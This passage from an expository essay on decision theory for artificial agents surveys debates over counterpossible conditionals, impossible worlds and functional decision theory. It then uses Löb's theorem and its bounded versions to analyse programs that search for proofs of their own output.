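Williamson also appeals to proofs by contradiction. Suppose that p is the largest prime, and let p! be the product of all the numbers from 1 to p. Then p! + 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any number from 2 to p, so no prime divides it, and it must itself be prime. But it is larger than p, so it must be composite. Mathematicians naturally express both steps as counterfactuals about what would be true if p were the largest prime. Williamson argues that a good theory should make these counterfactuals true. But a proof by contradiction has to show that an obscure impossibility implies an obvious one, and non-vacuists reject deduction within conditionals precisely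 so that it need not.

Berto and colleagues answer that context determines which facts we hold fixed. In a proof we hold ordinary arithmetic fixed, so both counterfactuals are true. In a discussion of whether the numbers might run out, we would not hold fixed that every number has a successor. Williamson objects that one could appeal to context to dismiss almost any valid argument, and that the proof remains compelling even when it brings out how absurd the supposition is. Berto and colleagues' reply does seem to show that non-vacuists can accept the proofs. But it also makes how much mathematics survives an impossible supposition depend on context, and an agent's programmer would have to specify how much survives.

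The same disagreement arises over an example of Nolan's. Someone asks me what 5 + 7 is, and I answer 11. If 5 + 7 were 13, would I have got the sum right? It seems not, since 11 is not 13. Williamson argues that it is also true that I would have got it right. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more subtractions of 1, 0 would be 1. Since I gave 0 right answers, I would then have given 1.

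According to Berto and colleagues, the argument that I would have been wrong is stronger than the argument that I would have been right. The first only requires holding fixed the question, my answer, and the fact that 11 is not 13. The second also requires the usual rules for subtracting 1 from both sides. But supposing that 5 + 7 is 13 already means supposing that addition works differently, so we have no reason to expect those rules to hold unless the context is something like a mathematical proof. The same reasoning would stop an agent from deriving 0 = 1 from 1 = 2, provided that somebody could specify in advance which rules of arithmetic to suspend.

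Williamson still has to explain why so many counterpossibles seem false. His shorter paper *Counterpossibles* suggests that we rely on a rule of thumb: if we accept one of "if P were true, Q would be true" and "if P were true, Q would be false", we reject the other. On the standard account, if the conditional we accept is true, rejecting the other is correct when P is possible but a mistake when P is impossible. In the Hobbes example, we accept that the children would not have cared, and then wrongly reject the claim that they would have.

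Williamson applies the same explanation to "if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be divisible by 3". It sounds false, because a number right after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But 288 is a multiple of 3, so if 289 were one too, their difference, 1, would also be a multiple of 3, and so would every whole number, including 290. Williamson thinks we accept whichever of two contradictory consequences we reach first and then stop looking. In his view, proponents of impossible worlds mistake this accident of reasoning for a fact about which worlds are closer. An agent that searched for proofs from an inconsistent supposition would have the same problem, because its answer would depend on which proof it found first.

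Berto and colleagues object that the rule makes the wrong predictions. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining" both seem true, but the rule requires us to reject one of them. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday" both seem false to them, but the rule leads us to reject one only if we accept the other. They also see no reason to think that we judge the Hobbes claim by first considering its opposite.

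Williamson's longer paper answers this last point by deriving the rule from our more general habit of supposing P, judging Q under that supposition, and giving the whole conditional the same verdict. We can then reject the claim about the children directly. This habit doesn't clearly explain the Tuesday pair, since someone who supposes that it is raining and not raining has no reason to reject either claim about the day. But Berto and colleagues offer only their own impression that people would call both conditionals false instead of declining to judge, so it is hard to say how much the example counts against him.

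### Bjerring's objection to maximal inconsistent worlds

Non-vacuists also disagree about what impossible worlds are like. A world is maximal if, for every statement, it contains the statement or its negation. Possible worlds are usually taken to be maximal and consistent, while Brogaard and Salerno take impossible worlds to be maximal and inconsistent. Bjerring argues that this view assigns the wrong truth values to many counterpossibles, focusing on those that suppose a different logic is correct.

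We can see a problem from his definitions. A set of statements is consistent if it contains exactly one of each statement and its negation, and contains "P and Q" exactly when it contains both P and Q. An inconsistent set must therefore break one of these rules. If it is also maximal, it must contain at least one of the following combinations:

- P together with "not P"
- "P and Q" together with "not P" or "not Q"
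- P and Q together with "not (P and Q)"

We can recognize each as a contradiction in a single step, and each is also a contradiction in intuitionistic logic. So no maximal inconsistent world obeys intuitionistic logic, which makes these worlds poor guides to what would be true if intuitionistic logic were correct.

A partly logical reasoner can spot a contradiction one step away but may miss one that takes a million steps to derive. Maximal impossible worlds cannot describe what such a reasoner considers possible, because every inconsistent maximal world contains a one-step contradiction. If the reasoner rules out all of those worlds, only the consistent ones remain, and we have described a perfect logician.

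Suppose a maximal world contains the code of A() and the correct starting state of the computer, but also the false statement "A() returns 2". For each step of the run, the world must contain either the statement that the computer is in the correct state or its negation. Since the world is right about the starting state and wrong about the result, there is a first step where it is wrong, and anyone who checked that step against the code would notice the error. A real reasoner might never check that step, so the world could still seem possible to it. But we would then need to describe which steps the reasoner checks, and the worlds alone don't provide that information.

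Bjerring considers two ways to avoid this problem. One is to follow Nolan in allowing partial worlds, which leave some statements undecided. A partial world could contain "A() returns 2" and omit the steps of the computation that contradict it, but the ranking would then have to determine which omissions are acceptable. The other, which Bjerring finds more promising, is to use worlds that are closed under a weaker logic. This restores some deductions, so less depends on the ranking, but it can also restore unwanted ones. If an agent's worlds obeyed the relevant arithmetic R#, then 1 = 2 would again imply 0 = 1, and all the payoffs would be equal.

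## Why impossible worlds have not given a decision rule

An agent may not need a complete account of impossible worlds. It needs to know what would happen if its own output were different, but not what would happen if 13 were not prime. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) suggest in *Functional Decision Theory* that this narrower task may be easier, and they propose a decision rule that depends on solving it.

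### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a close relative of UDT. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent compares whole policies, as in Dai's revised theory, but they present FDT in terms of single actions.

Functional decision theory relies on a relation called subjunctive dependence. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 when people enter 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but both results depend on the same sum. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice and an accurate prediction of it both depend on the agent's decision function. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are not related in this way, because buying a green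 one in Paris instead would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

Yudkowsky and Soares first write the rule like this:

FDT*(P, x) = the action a that maximizes E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what it has observed, V is the value of the outcome, and E(V | …) is the expected value of V under the supposition after the bar. The "true" operator adjusts P to describe a situation where a given logical statement holds. In this formula, the statement is that FDT returns a on inputs P and x.

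A mathematical function has exactly one output for given inputs, so "FDT(P, x) = a" is necessarily false for every action except one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their agent must evaluate counterpossibles, which are conditionals with impossible antecedents. They call the lack of a satisfactory account of these conditionals the main drawback of FDT compared with causal decision theory.

They also admit that they don't know how to define "true". They replace it with an operation called "do", which Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about causes. Pearl draws a graph with a node for each variable and arrows from each variable to the ones it directly affects. Applying "do" to a node means cutting the arrows into it and setting its value, as causal decision theory does with the agent's act. FDT does this with a graph G that includes a node for the output of the agent's decision function:

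FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. In the graph, arrows lead from the function's output to both the agent's act and the prediction. If we set the output to "take one box", the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, and the expected payoff is $990,000. If we set it to "take both", the box is full with probability 0.01, and the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. A causal decision theorist would set the node for the act instead, which leaves the prediction unchanged and makes taking both boxes look better.

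The calculation avoids explosion because cutting the arrows into the output node removes the code and arithmetic that determine the output, leaving nothing in the graph that contradicts the supposition. But whoever drew the graph has already decided that the prediction changes with the output.

### Drawing the graph

Soares and Fallenstein considered a graph of this kind for UDT and found no principled way to draw it. In their Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents, a node for the algorithm A() has arrows to both players' actions. To draw those arrows, we have to recognize that two physical processes carry out the same algorithm, even if one program is written in a different programming language or deliberately disguised.

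Recognizing exact copies would still not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In their game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the graph has an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's action, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If we leave the arrow out, the opponent's action stays the same whatever the agent does, so the recommendation changes to defecting, which is better by 1.

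The graph also needs a rule for how a change in one algorithm's output affects others. This is simple for an opponent that explicitly copies the agent 80% of the time. But other algorithms may be correlated with the agent's without referring to it, for example because they use a rough model of how the agent behaves. Soares and Fallenstein could not say how changes should spread to these algorithms, and then tried using formal proofs to trace the effects.

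Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given. They point out that Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has explained how to infer other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call this gap perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and are unsure whether Pearl's framework can solve it. An experimenter can flip a switch to find out whether it controls a lamp, but nobody can make a mathematical function return a different output and watch what changes.

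They still think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical, because people already reason about such things. Mathematicians readily discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. People can also notice that someone is predicting them and consider how their choices bear on the prediction.

The mathematicians' example is limited because they don't yet know which supposition is impossible, whereas an agent that knows its output knows that any other output is impossible. Soares and Fallenstein give a better example using the claim that P = NP, which means roughly that whenever a computer can check a solution to a problem quickly, it can also find one quickly. If P = NP, much of the cryptography that protects the internet would fail, and this conditional would seem just as reasonable after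 somebody proved that P ≠ NP. The example is evidence that people can reason about known impossibilities, but a programmer can't learn from it how they do it.

### If supposing works as it does in a proof by contradiction

Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, doubts that there is a suitable way to suppose a mathematical falsehood. Like Williamson, he points in *On Functional Decision Theory* to proofs by contradiction, where mathematicians accept whatever they can derive from an impossible supposition. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, supposing that FDT takes both boxes implies everything, including that the opaque box is empty, that it contains $1,000,000, and that it contains a round square.

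Schwarz says he is ignoring the difference between mathematical truth and provability, and that the difference "won't help", but he doesn't argue for this. The argument that an updateless agent escapes explosion depends on that difference, because a false statement that T can't refute leads to no contradiction in T.

A defender of FDT could also reject the comparison with proofs by contradiction. In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) answer the derivation of 0 = 1 from "5 + 7 is 13" much as Berto and colleagues do, by objecting that it keeps too much of actual mathematics. They compare this to asking what would have happened if John had worn a blue jacket to a photo shoot instead of his green one. When we suppose this, we normally drop the fact that he wore the green jacket. Someone who kept that fact might reason that the blue jacket would be green,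 and therefore that blue would be green.

In a mathematical counterfactual, we might drop the fact that 5 + 7 is 12, or the rule that we can subtract the same number from both sides of an equation. Baron and colleagues regard this choice as the ordinary problem of deciding what to hold fixed in a counterfactual, and are not convinced that it is harder in mathematics. That seems a good answer to the charge that every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is trivial, but it doesn't tell an agent which facts to keep.

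### Whether the probabilities still make sense

Even if we block explosion, FDT needs probabilities to calculate expected values. Schwarz suspects that supposing something impossible would leave the agent with numbers that are not probabilities. After supposing that A() returns 2, the agent should presumably still be certain of elementary arithmetic, since it couldn't calculate anything if it weren't sure whether 0 = 1. If it is also certain of its code, the code and arithmetic together imply that A() returns 1. The probability axioms would then require "A() returns 1" to have probability 1, although the supposition gives probability 1 to "A() returns 2".

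Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT satisfies a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which shows that agents whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions will want to maximize expected utility. But Schwarz points out that Joyce assumes an agent's probabilities remain coherent under a supposition.

Kocurek replies in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the objection confuses the agent's use of words such as "not" with the theorist's. When we suppose that it is both raining and not raining, we consider impossible worlds where "it is raining" and "it is not raining" both count as true, so both sentences have probability 1. This breaks the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add to 1.

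But the theorist can describe the same worlds with a "not" that always follows the classical rule. In this sense, it is not raining at a world exactly when "it is raining" does not count as true there. "It is raining" counts as true at every world we are considering, so the theorist's negation has probability 0, and the two probabilities again add up to 1. The theorist's axioms hold even though the agent's sentences contradict each other.

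This seems to answer the objection that the probabilities are incoherent, but it does not settle which probabilities an agent should have. The axioms allow the agent to be certain that taking both boxes pays $1,000, or to be certain that it pays $5 billion. An expected value also requires one payoff per world. If an impossible world contains both "U() = 1,000" and "U() = 1,000,000", someone has to decide which number to use.

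### Which mathematical facts would change

To set the probabilities, we need to know what else would be different if the agent's function had another output. Schwarz asks whether FDT's recommendation in an unrelated problem would stay the same if its recommendation in Newcomb's problem were different. If it would change, the agent might choose an action in Newcomb's problem because of the benefits of a different action in the other problem.

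Schwarz also notes that the supposition concerns every agent that follows FDT, at any time and place. In one of his examples, I am deciding whether to have children and know that they would make my life miserable. I have reason to believe that my father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, I might never have existed, and I would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that I have children, even though my father made his choice long ago. Schwarz thinks that in this case followers of FDT have much worse lives than causal decision theorists.

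Baron and colleagues offer a general procedure for conditionals about mathematics. We hold some facts fixed, change the fact named in the if-clause, and trace the effects through the rest. They apply it to North American cicadas, some of which have 13-year life cycles and others 17-year ones. Biologists have explained these lengths by the fact that 13 and 17 are prime. A cicada with a 14-year cycle would coincide with predators on cycles of 1, 2, 7 or 14 years, while one with a 13-year cycle coincides only with those on cycles of 1 or 13 years. Baron and colleagues ask how cicadas would be affected if a number such as 13 were not prime, and model the answer with structural equations, which specify how each variable depends on others.

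*A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, 2020) extends the approach to cases where one mathematical fact explains another. Halpern similarly allows causal models in which the prime number 4373 is not prime, to explain a fact about sums of squares. These explanations are closer to what FDT needs, because the agent has to know how a change in one function's output would affect the outputs of others.

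However, in the cicada paper, Baron and colleagues assume that the counterfactuals behind a good explanation are true, then look for a procedure that gives those answers. That is reasonable if we already accept the explanation and want to understand how it works. But an agent doesn't know the right answers in advance, and needs the procedure to find out whether a predictor's output would change if its own output did.

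*Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* argues that the cicada example changes the structure of the numbers, so the conditional is no longer about the natural numbers. Baron and colleagues had considered a similar worry. They think that if 17 were composite, it would keep many of its properties, such as coming between 16 and 18, and that we can stipulate that we are talking about 17. The same question arises for the agent's code, because a function that returns 2 may be too different from A() to count as the same function.

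Kocurek suggests looking for these dependencies by reinterpreting words. We consider different meanings for the terms in the if-clause, find combinations of a meaning and a world that make the if-clause true, and check whether the then-clause is true there too. He and Ethan Jerzak showed that for simple counterfactual sentences this produces the same logic as impossible worlds. This approach also gives a reason to think we can know some counterpossibles, since people can reason about what their words might have meant.

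Baron and colleagues reject a simpler version of this idea, which says that we only ever suppose things about language, never about mathematics. Either the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, or its negation is impossible. But when we consider the impossible one, we don't seem to change what "the Riemann hypothesis" means.

Kocurek's method also requires us to choose what to reinterpret. If we reinterpret "A()" as a function that returns 2, everything in the code of U() that uses the name "A()" changes too. A predictor that uses a differently written program might not contain that name, so we would have to decide whether to reinterpret its program as well. Kocurek grants that context determines which reinterpretations are reasonable, and that in this sense the problem remains. He also suggests that artificial agents might learn from typical cases which graphs or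 rankings earn the most utility, though he would prefer an explanation of how they should assess the conditionals.

### Whether the agent must suppose something impossible

FDT may create this difficulty unnecessarily. Schwarz asks why the agent can't suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes both boxes. Such agents exist in possible worlds, even if they don't follow FDT. He finds that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, without explaining why, that the agent is certain it follows FDT and holds this fixed in every supposition.

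Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the output of the agent's actual function, d. To keep the prediction in line with the choice, the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating d as if it behaved like the other function. The agent would then again be asking what would happen if d had a different output.

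This answer depends on when the change happens. If the agent had used the other function all along, the predictor would have examined that function instead of d and predicted its output in the ordinary way, so the agent doesn't need to suppose anything impossible about d.

Kocurek makes the alternative precise by distinguishing two readings of "the agent's algorithm". It can mean the particular function that the agent actually uses (the de re reading) or whatever function the agent uses in the world under consideration (the de dicto reading). "The number of planets" has the same two readings. That number is 8, and 8 could not have been odd, but the number of planets could have been odd, because there could have been nine. On the de dicto reading, "the agent's algorithm recommends taking both boxes" is false but could have been true.

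Kocurek argues that the de dicto reading is enough to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and to give FDT's usual answers in two other standard cases. He also thinks this reading suits people better, since most of us don't know which function describes our decision-making.

It is less clear that this works for two agents that have the same algorithm by coincidence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two species might independently develop the same decision theory. If I had used a different algorithm, a stranger in a distant galaxy wouldn't necessarily have used it too. We could hold fixed that our algorithms match, but then we would again be deciding by hand what changes with the agent.

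The impossible supposition returns under a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let δ be the algorithm the agent actually uses, and let δ̂ be whatever algorithm it uses in a given world. With P(X ‖ Y) for the probability of X on the supposition that Y, the condition is:

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂ recommends a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ recommends a) = 1

The agent remains certain that it would still be using δ, whichever action it supposes its algorithm recommends. Given this and some modest further assumptions, the two readings give the same results. If δ doesn't actually recommend a, then supposing that its algorithm recommends a takes the agent to an impossible world where δ does. Kocurek notes that this violates Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, because the supposition would also be true in a possible world.

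Kocurek thinks people rarely satisfy the condition, though someone might after years of therapy or many brain scans. The condition may be more appropriate for artificial agents that can read their own source code, which are the agents FDT's developers had in mind. But an agent can know its code without holding it fixed in every supposition, just as I can know that I dropped a plate and still ask what would have happened if I hadn't.

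### Letting the source code change

Jessica Taylor has proposed treating source code in this way. Suppose a robot reads its source code, A, and takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A always returns X in that situation. Taylor's view is that if the robot had taken Y, its code would have been different, say B, and it would have read B instead of A. Something would have led its programmers to write B. This imagined world is consistent, but it differs from ours before the robot acted.

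Under what Taylor calls policy-dependent source code, the code an agent finds that it has depends on its whole policy. An agent that proves its code A returns X therefore learns nothing about what would happen if it took Y, because it would not have had code A in that case.

One objection is that worlds with different code may be too different from ours to guide a decision. Suppose a robot has repeatedly chosen between left and right, and left has always given a reward of 10. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right after that history. Perhaps such code exists mainly in unusual worlds where the reward for going right is 100. The robot then goes right to collect a reward that its own world doesn't offer. Taylor replied that it would be even stranger for the code of a known optimizer to choose right when left is obviously better. Even if so, this doesn't show that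 the reward in the unusual world is relevant to the robot's choice.

We could try to avoid these worlds by changing as little as possible, so that the imagined code is identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation. This is a standard way to construct counterfactuals in Pearl's framework. It keeps the rest of the world close to ours, but we still have to say which of the world's other programs change with the agent's code.

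### Forgetting which action is possible

Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes removing information until more than one action is consistent with what remains. His example is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where a perfect predictor puts $1,000,000 in one of two boxes only if the agent would take just that box on seeing the money. An agent that sees the money can work out that it will take one box, so only that action is consistent with what it knows.

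Leong would erase both the agent's knowledge of its choice and the fact that the box is full. Two kinds of agent are then possible. One sees a full box, takes it alone and gets $1,000,000. The other sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. The comparison favors taking one box. The second kind of agent never sees a full box, but the predictor still has to work out what it would do if it did. Leong therefore has the predictor simulate the agent's response to an input that represents a full box.

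Erasing too much of what the agent knows can make the comparison useless. Suppose that agents who take one box are later offered a choice between $1,000 and $2,000, and those who take both are offered nothing or $10 million. To predict the later choice, the agent needs to know that it maximizes utility, but that knowledge may also reveal its first choice. Leong solves this by comparing policies that cover all the choices.

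A commenter objected that forgetting leaves so many details open that it hardly simplifies the problem. We would need to know what to forget, just as we needed to know which arrows to draw. Leong answered that the proposal was at an early stage, and that caring about consistent situations is easier to justify than caring about inconsistent ones.

The commenter also doubted that an agent could do the forgetting itself. A person analyzing the problem can see that the contents of the box should be erased, but the agent lacks this outside view. Leong's general method is to replace the agent's function with a similar one that has a different output, and to make the same replacement in every process that subjunctively depends on the agent. This assumes we already know which processes those are.

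### Denying that there is a fact about what would have happened

Taylor's other alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there are facts about what the agent does and observes, but none about what would have happened if it had acted differently. While deciding, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so several actions are possible as far as it knows. It can look for material conditionals of the form "if I take this action, that will follow" and choose the action with the best guaranteed result. This doesn't require impossible worlds or a graph of logical dependence.

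Such conditionals are useful only while the agent doesn't know its action. Once it knows that it takes X, every conditional that begins "if I take Y" is vacuously true. An observer who can predict the agent's action can't use the conditionals that guided the agent, because to the observer they are all trivial. Taylor came to prefer policy-dependent source code partly because this problem makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice.

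The agent could rule out its alternatives too early. If it proves that it will take X while it is still deciding, it can also prove that taking Y would be disastrous, and may take X for that reason. Nonrealism therefore needs a guarantee that the agent can't prove which action it will take until it has decided.

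## When a computation can and cannot prove its own output

The argument that an updateless agent escapes explosion is meant to provide this guarantee. It relies mainly on the premise that no computation can prove its own output, because a program that could do so could also return the opposite. We can test this premise by writing that program and working out what it does.

### A program that contradicts its own predictions

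Let D() be a program that has access to its own source code and searches for proofs, at most N characters long, about what it will return.

```
D():
    check every string of up to N characters
        if one is a T-proof that D() = 1, return 2
    check every string of up to N characters again
        if one is a T-proof that D() = 2, return 1
    return 1
```

D() tries every string of up to N characters in alphabetical order and mechanically checks whether each one is a proof in T. The search is extremely slow, but there are only finitely many strings to try, so D() always returns something. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) uses the same search method for its agents.

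If a program stops and returns a value, T proves that it returns that value. The code determines the computer's first state, and fixed rules determine each later state from the one before. T can express these rules as arithmetic, so a proof can go through the states of any finished run one at a time, just as the proof that 1 + 1 = 2 applied the axioms for addition one at a time. The proof may be enormous if the run is long.

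Suppose that T is consistent. If D() finds a proof that D() = 1, it returns 2. Since that run has finished, T also proves that D() = 2. So T proves that 1 = 2, which contradicts its consistency. If D() instead finds a proof that D() = 2, it returns 1, so T also proves that D() = 1, and we get the same contradiction. D() therefore finds neither proof, reaches its last line and returns 1.

This argument only requires T to be consistent. If we also assume that T is sound, we can shorten it, because D() makes any statement it finds a proof of false, and a sound theory doesn't prove false statements about numbers. We can't drop consistency, because an inconsistent T proves every statement, so if N is large enough, D() finds a proof that D() = 1 and returns 2.

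The premise therefore holds for D(), which cannot prove its own output. Yet we have just proved in a few lines that D() returns 1.

### Who can prove what D() returns

T can also prove that D() = 1, because D() halts. Any such proof must be longer than N characters, since D() checked every string up to that length and rejected it. A proof that traces the run of D() is much longer than N. If proofs use 50 different symbols and N is 1,000, there are about 10^1699 strings of exactly 1,000 characters, and the proof must show that D() rejects each one.

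An observer who searched far enough would find the proof. This causes no contradiction, because D() doesn't react to what the observer finds. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir Nesov, 2012) makes the same point about updateless agents. What such an agent actually decides is provable, so the best we can hope for is that the agent doesn't find the proof before it decides.

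The observer can also shorten its proof by assuming that T is consistent. Our own proof was short because we made that assumption, and a theory with it as an extra axiom can prove D() = 1 almost as quickly. T can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. But for any particular number M, it can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction shorter than M characters. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) gives bounds on how long such a proof has to be in Peano arithmetic. Harvey Friedman showed that it needs at least M^ε characters, for some fixed ε > 0, and Pavel Pudlák showed that it needs no more than a fixed power of M.

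We can use Pudlák's bound to shorten the proof that D() = 1. Suppose T had a proof of D() = 1 at most N characters long. T could then prove D() = 2 by checking that one proof, because D() returns 2 if its first search finds such a proof. The resulting contradiction would have a proof whose length is at most some fixed power of N. So T can prove that no contradiction has a proof that short, and conclude that D() = 1. The length of the whole proof grows as a power of N, while the trace grows exponentially.

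Any proof in T that D() = 1 must be longer than N characters, or D() would find it. This is roughly why Friedman's lower bound holds. If T had too short a proof that it has no short contradictions, it would also have a proof of D() = 1 short enough for D() to find. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) describes the proofs of such lower bounds as finite versions of Gödel's original argument. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) uses a sentence that is true exactly when it has no T-proof of up to m characters. "D() = 1" is a sentence of this kind with m = N, because D() returns 1 exactly when its first search fails.

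An observer with a weaker theory than D() may have no such shortcut. Suppose D() searches for proofs in T plus the axiom that T is consistent, while the observer uses only T. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), T can prove by brute force that the stronger theory has no proof of a contradiction up to n characters long, but the length of these brute-force proofs grows exponentially with n. The paper repeats a conjecture that no polynomial-length proofs exist. If the conjecture is true, the observer's proofs of what D() returns also grow faster than any fixed power of N.

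### Programs that do prove their own output

The unrestricted premise fails for a very simple program:

```
C():
    check every string of up to N characters
        if one is a T-proof that C() = 1, print it
    return 1
```

C() returns 1 whatever its search finds. T can prove this from the code, because the search has to end and the next line returns 1. The proof doesn't need to trace the search step by step, so its length hardly depends on N. Critch and colleagues say that a proof of a similarly simple fact about a program should take no more than a billion characters in any reasonable system. So if N is a billion, C() should print a proof that it returns 1, and then return 1.

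We might object that C() ignores what it has proved. *AI cooperation in practice*, a post on LessWrong, asks about a program whose output depends on the search. With 2 as the fallback value instead of the original 0, it looks like this:

```
L():
    check every string of up to N characters
        if one is a T-proof that L() = 1, return 1
    return 2
```

L() returns 1 if there is a short enough proof that L() = 1, and 2 otherwise, so both answers seem possible at first. One commenter on the post argued that L() can't return 1 because it would first have to determine whether it will return 1, which requires determining the same thing again, and so on until the search runs out.

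Most people who meet the problem seem to agree with the commenter. Critch and colleagues presented a version of it to a total of around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. In their version, an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself and cooperates only if it finds a proof that the copy cooperates. When the limit on proof length is large enough, the search succeeds and both copies cooperate, just as L() finds a proof and returns 1. But after about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% of the audience conjectured that the search would fail and the agent would defect.

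### Löb's theorem

The reason is Löb's theorem: if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. If T is sound, then "if T proves P, then P" is true for every statement P about numbers, but T can prove this conditional only when it can prove P.

To prove the theorem, we write a sentence S that T proves to be equivalent to "if T proves S, then P". S refers to itself much as a program can contain its own source code. The proof also requires that whenever T proves a sentence, T can prove that it has done so, and that T can prove this general fact about itself. T must also be able to prove that its theorems are closed under modus ponens.

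```
1. S is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P".              construction of S
2. If T proves S, then T proves "if T proves S, then P".    from line 1
3. If T proves S, then T proves "T proves S".               T can verify its proofs
4. If T proves S, then T proves P.                          from lines 2 and 3
5. If T proves P, then P.                                   the theorem's condition
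6. If T proves S, then P.                                   from lines 4 and 5
7. S                                                        from lines 1 and 6
8. T proves S.                                              T verifies the proof of line 7
9. P                                                        from lines 6 and 8
```

Every line is a theorem of T, including P at the end.

Now suppose that L() has no length limit and searches through all T-proofs in order of length. If T proves that L() = 1, the search will eventually reach a proof, and L() will return 1. T can prove this implication from L's code, so by Löb's theorem, T proves that L() = 1. L() therefore finds a proof and returns 1.

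Another commenter on the LessWrong post objected that "if it is provable that the program returns 1, then it returns 1" holds for every program, so we can't learn anything about this one from it. The conditional is true of every program if T is sound, but Löb's theorem requires T to prove it. T can prove it for L() because the code of L() returns 1 on finding a proof. From the code of D(), T instead proves that if there is a proof of D() = 1 with up to N characters, then D() = 2.

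### What changes when proofs have a maximum length

If L() stops searching at N characters, a longer proof that L() = 1 doesn't affect what it returns. T can then prove from the code only that if L() = 1 has a proof of at most N characters, L() returns 1. This is weaker than the condition in Löb's theorem, which covers proofs of any length, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

A wiki version of *AI cooperation in practice*, by the puzzle's author, Cousin it, repeats the proof of Löb's theorem with a length limit at each step where T refers to its own proofs. The proof has twelve steps and six limits, and every limit must be smaller than the maximum length that the program searches. A commenter asked how we could know that the limits would fit, since one of them might always have to exceed the maximum, however large we make it.

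Critch's *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019) proves a general theorem that settles this, given some assumptions about the proof system. Let L_k() be the version of L() that searches up to k characters. In our case, the theorem has the following form:

- Suppose T proves that, for every k above some number, if there is a T-proof of L_k() = 1 with up to k characters, then L_k() = 1.
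- Then there is some number k₂ such that T proves that L_k() = 1 for every k greater than k₂.

T proves the supposition from the code, so it also proves the conclusion, a single general statement whose proof has a fixed length. Applying that statement to a particular k adds only a few lines that mention k, and the number of digits in k grows only as log k. For large enough k, the proof that L_k() = 1 therefore fits within k characters, and L_k() finds it. For small k the search can still fail. No useful proof fits within 10 characters, so L_10() returns 2.

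The assumptions about the proof system concern how efficiently T can verify its own proofs. Critch and colleagues assume that the length T needs to expand and check a proof is proportional to the length of the original. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that the theorem still holds under the weaker assumption that this length is polynomial in that of the original.

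Löb's theorem applies whether or not the output is a good one. Critch and colleagues also consider an agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. When this agent plays against a copy of itself and the limit on proof length is large, each copy finds a proof that the other will defect, so both defect. This happens even though the agent sounds more generous than the one that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. An agent can therefore harm itself if it takes an action because it has proved that it will.

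### Why endless self-simulation is not the reason

The LessWrong commenter who proposed the escape argument blamed an endless regress of self-simulation. This is a good explanation of why simulation fails. If a program runs an exact copy of itself to the end before returning, the copy has to do the same, so neither returns. A time limit doesn't help. Suppose the program's whole run takes 1,000 steps, and simulating each step takes at least one. Simulating the run would take all 1,000 steps, leaving none to use the result.

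But a program that runs a copy of itself never finishes, even if it returns the same value as the copy, so contradicting the prediction doesn't cause the failure. If this regress also prevented self-prediction by proof, C() and L() would fail along with D(). They succeed, so the regress can't explain why D() fails. D() finds no proof because it would contradict any proof it found.

A proof about a program doesn't have to trace every step the program runs. If a program counts to a trillion and then returns 1, we can prove that it returns 1 by reading its code, without doing the counting. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) has a more extreme example, a function that grows so fast that a proof that traces its calculation is very long even for small inputs. Peano arithmetic can still prove that the calculation for input n finishes, with proofs whose length is only polynomial in n.

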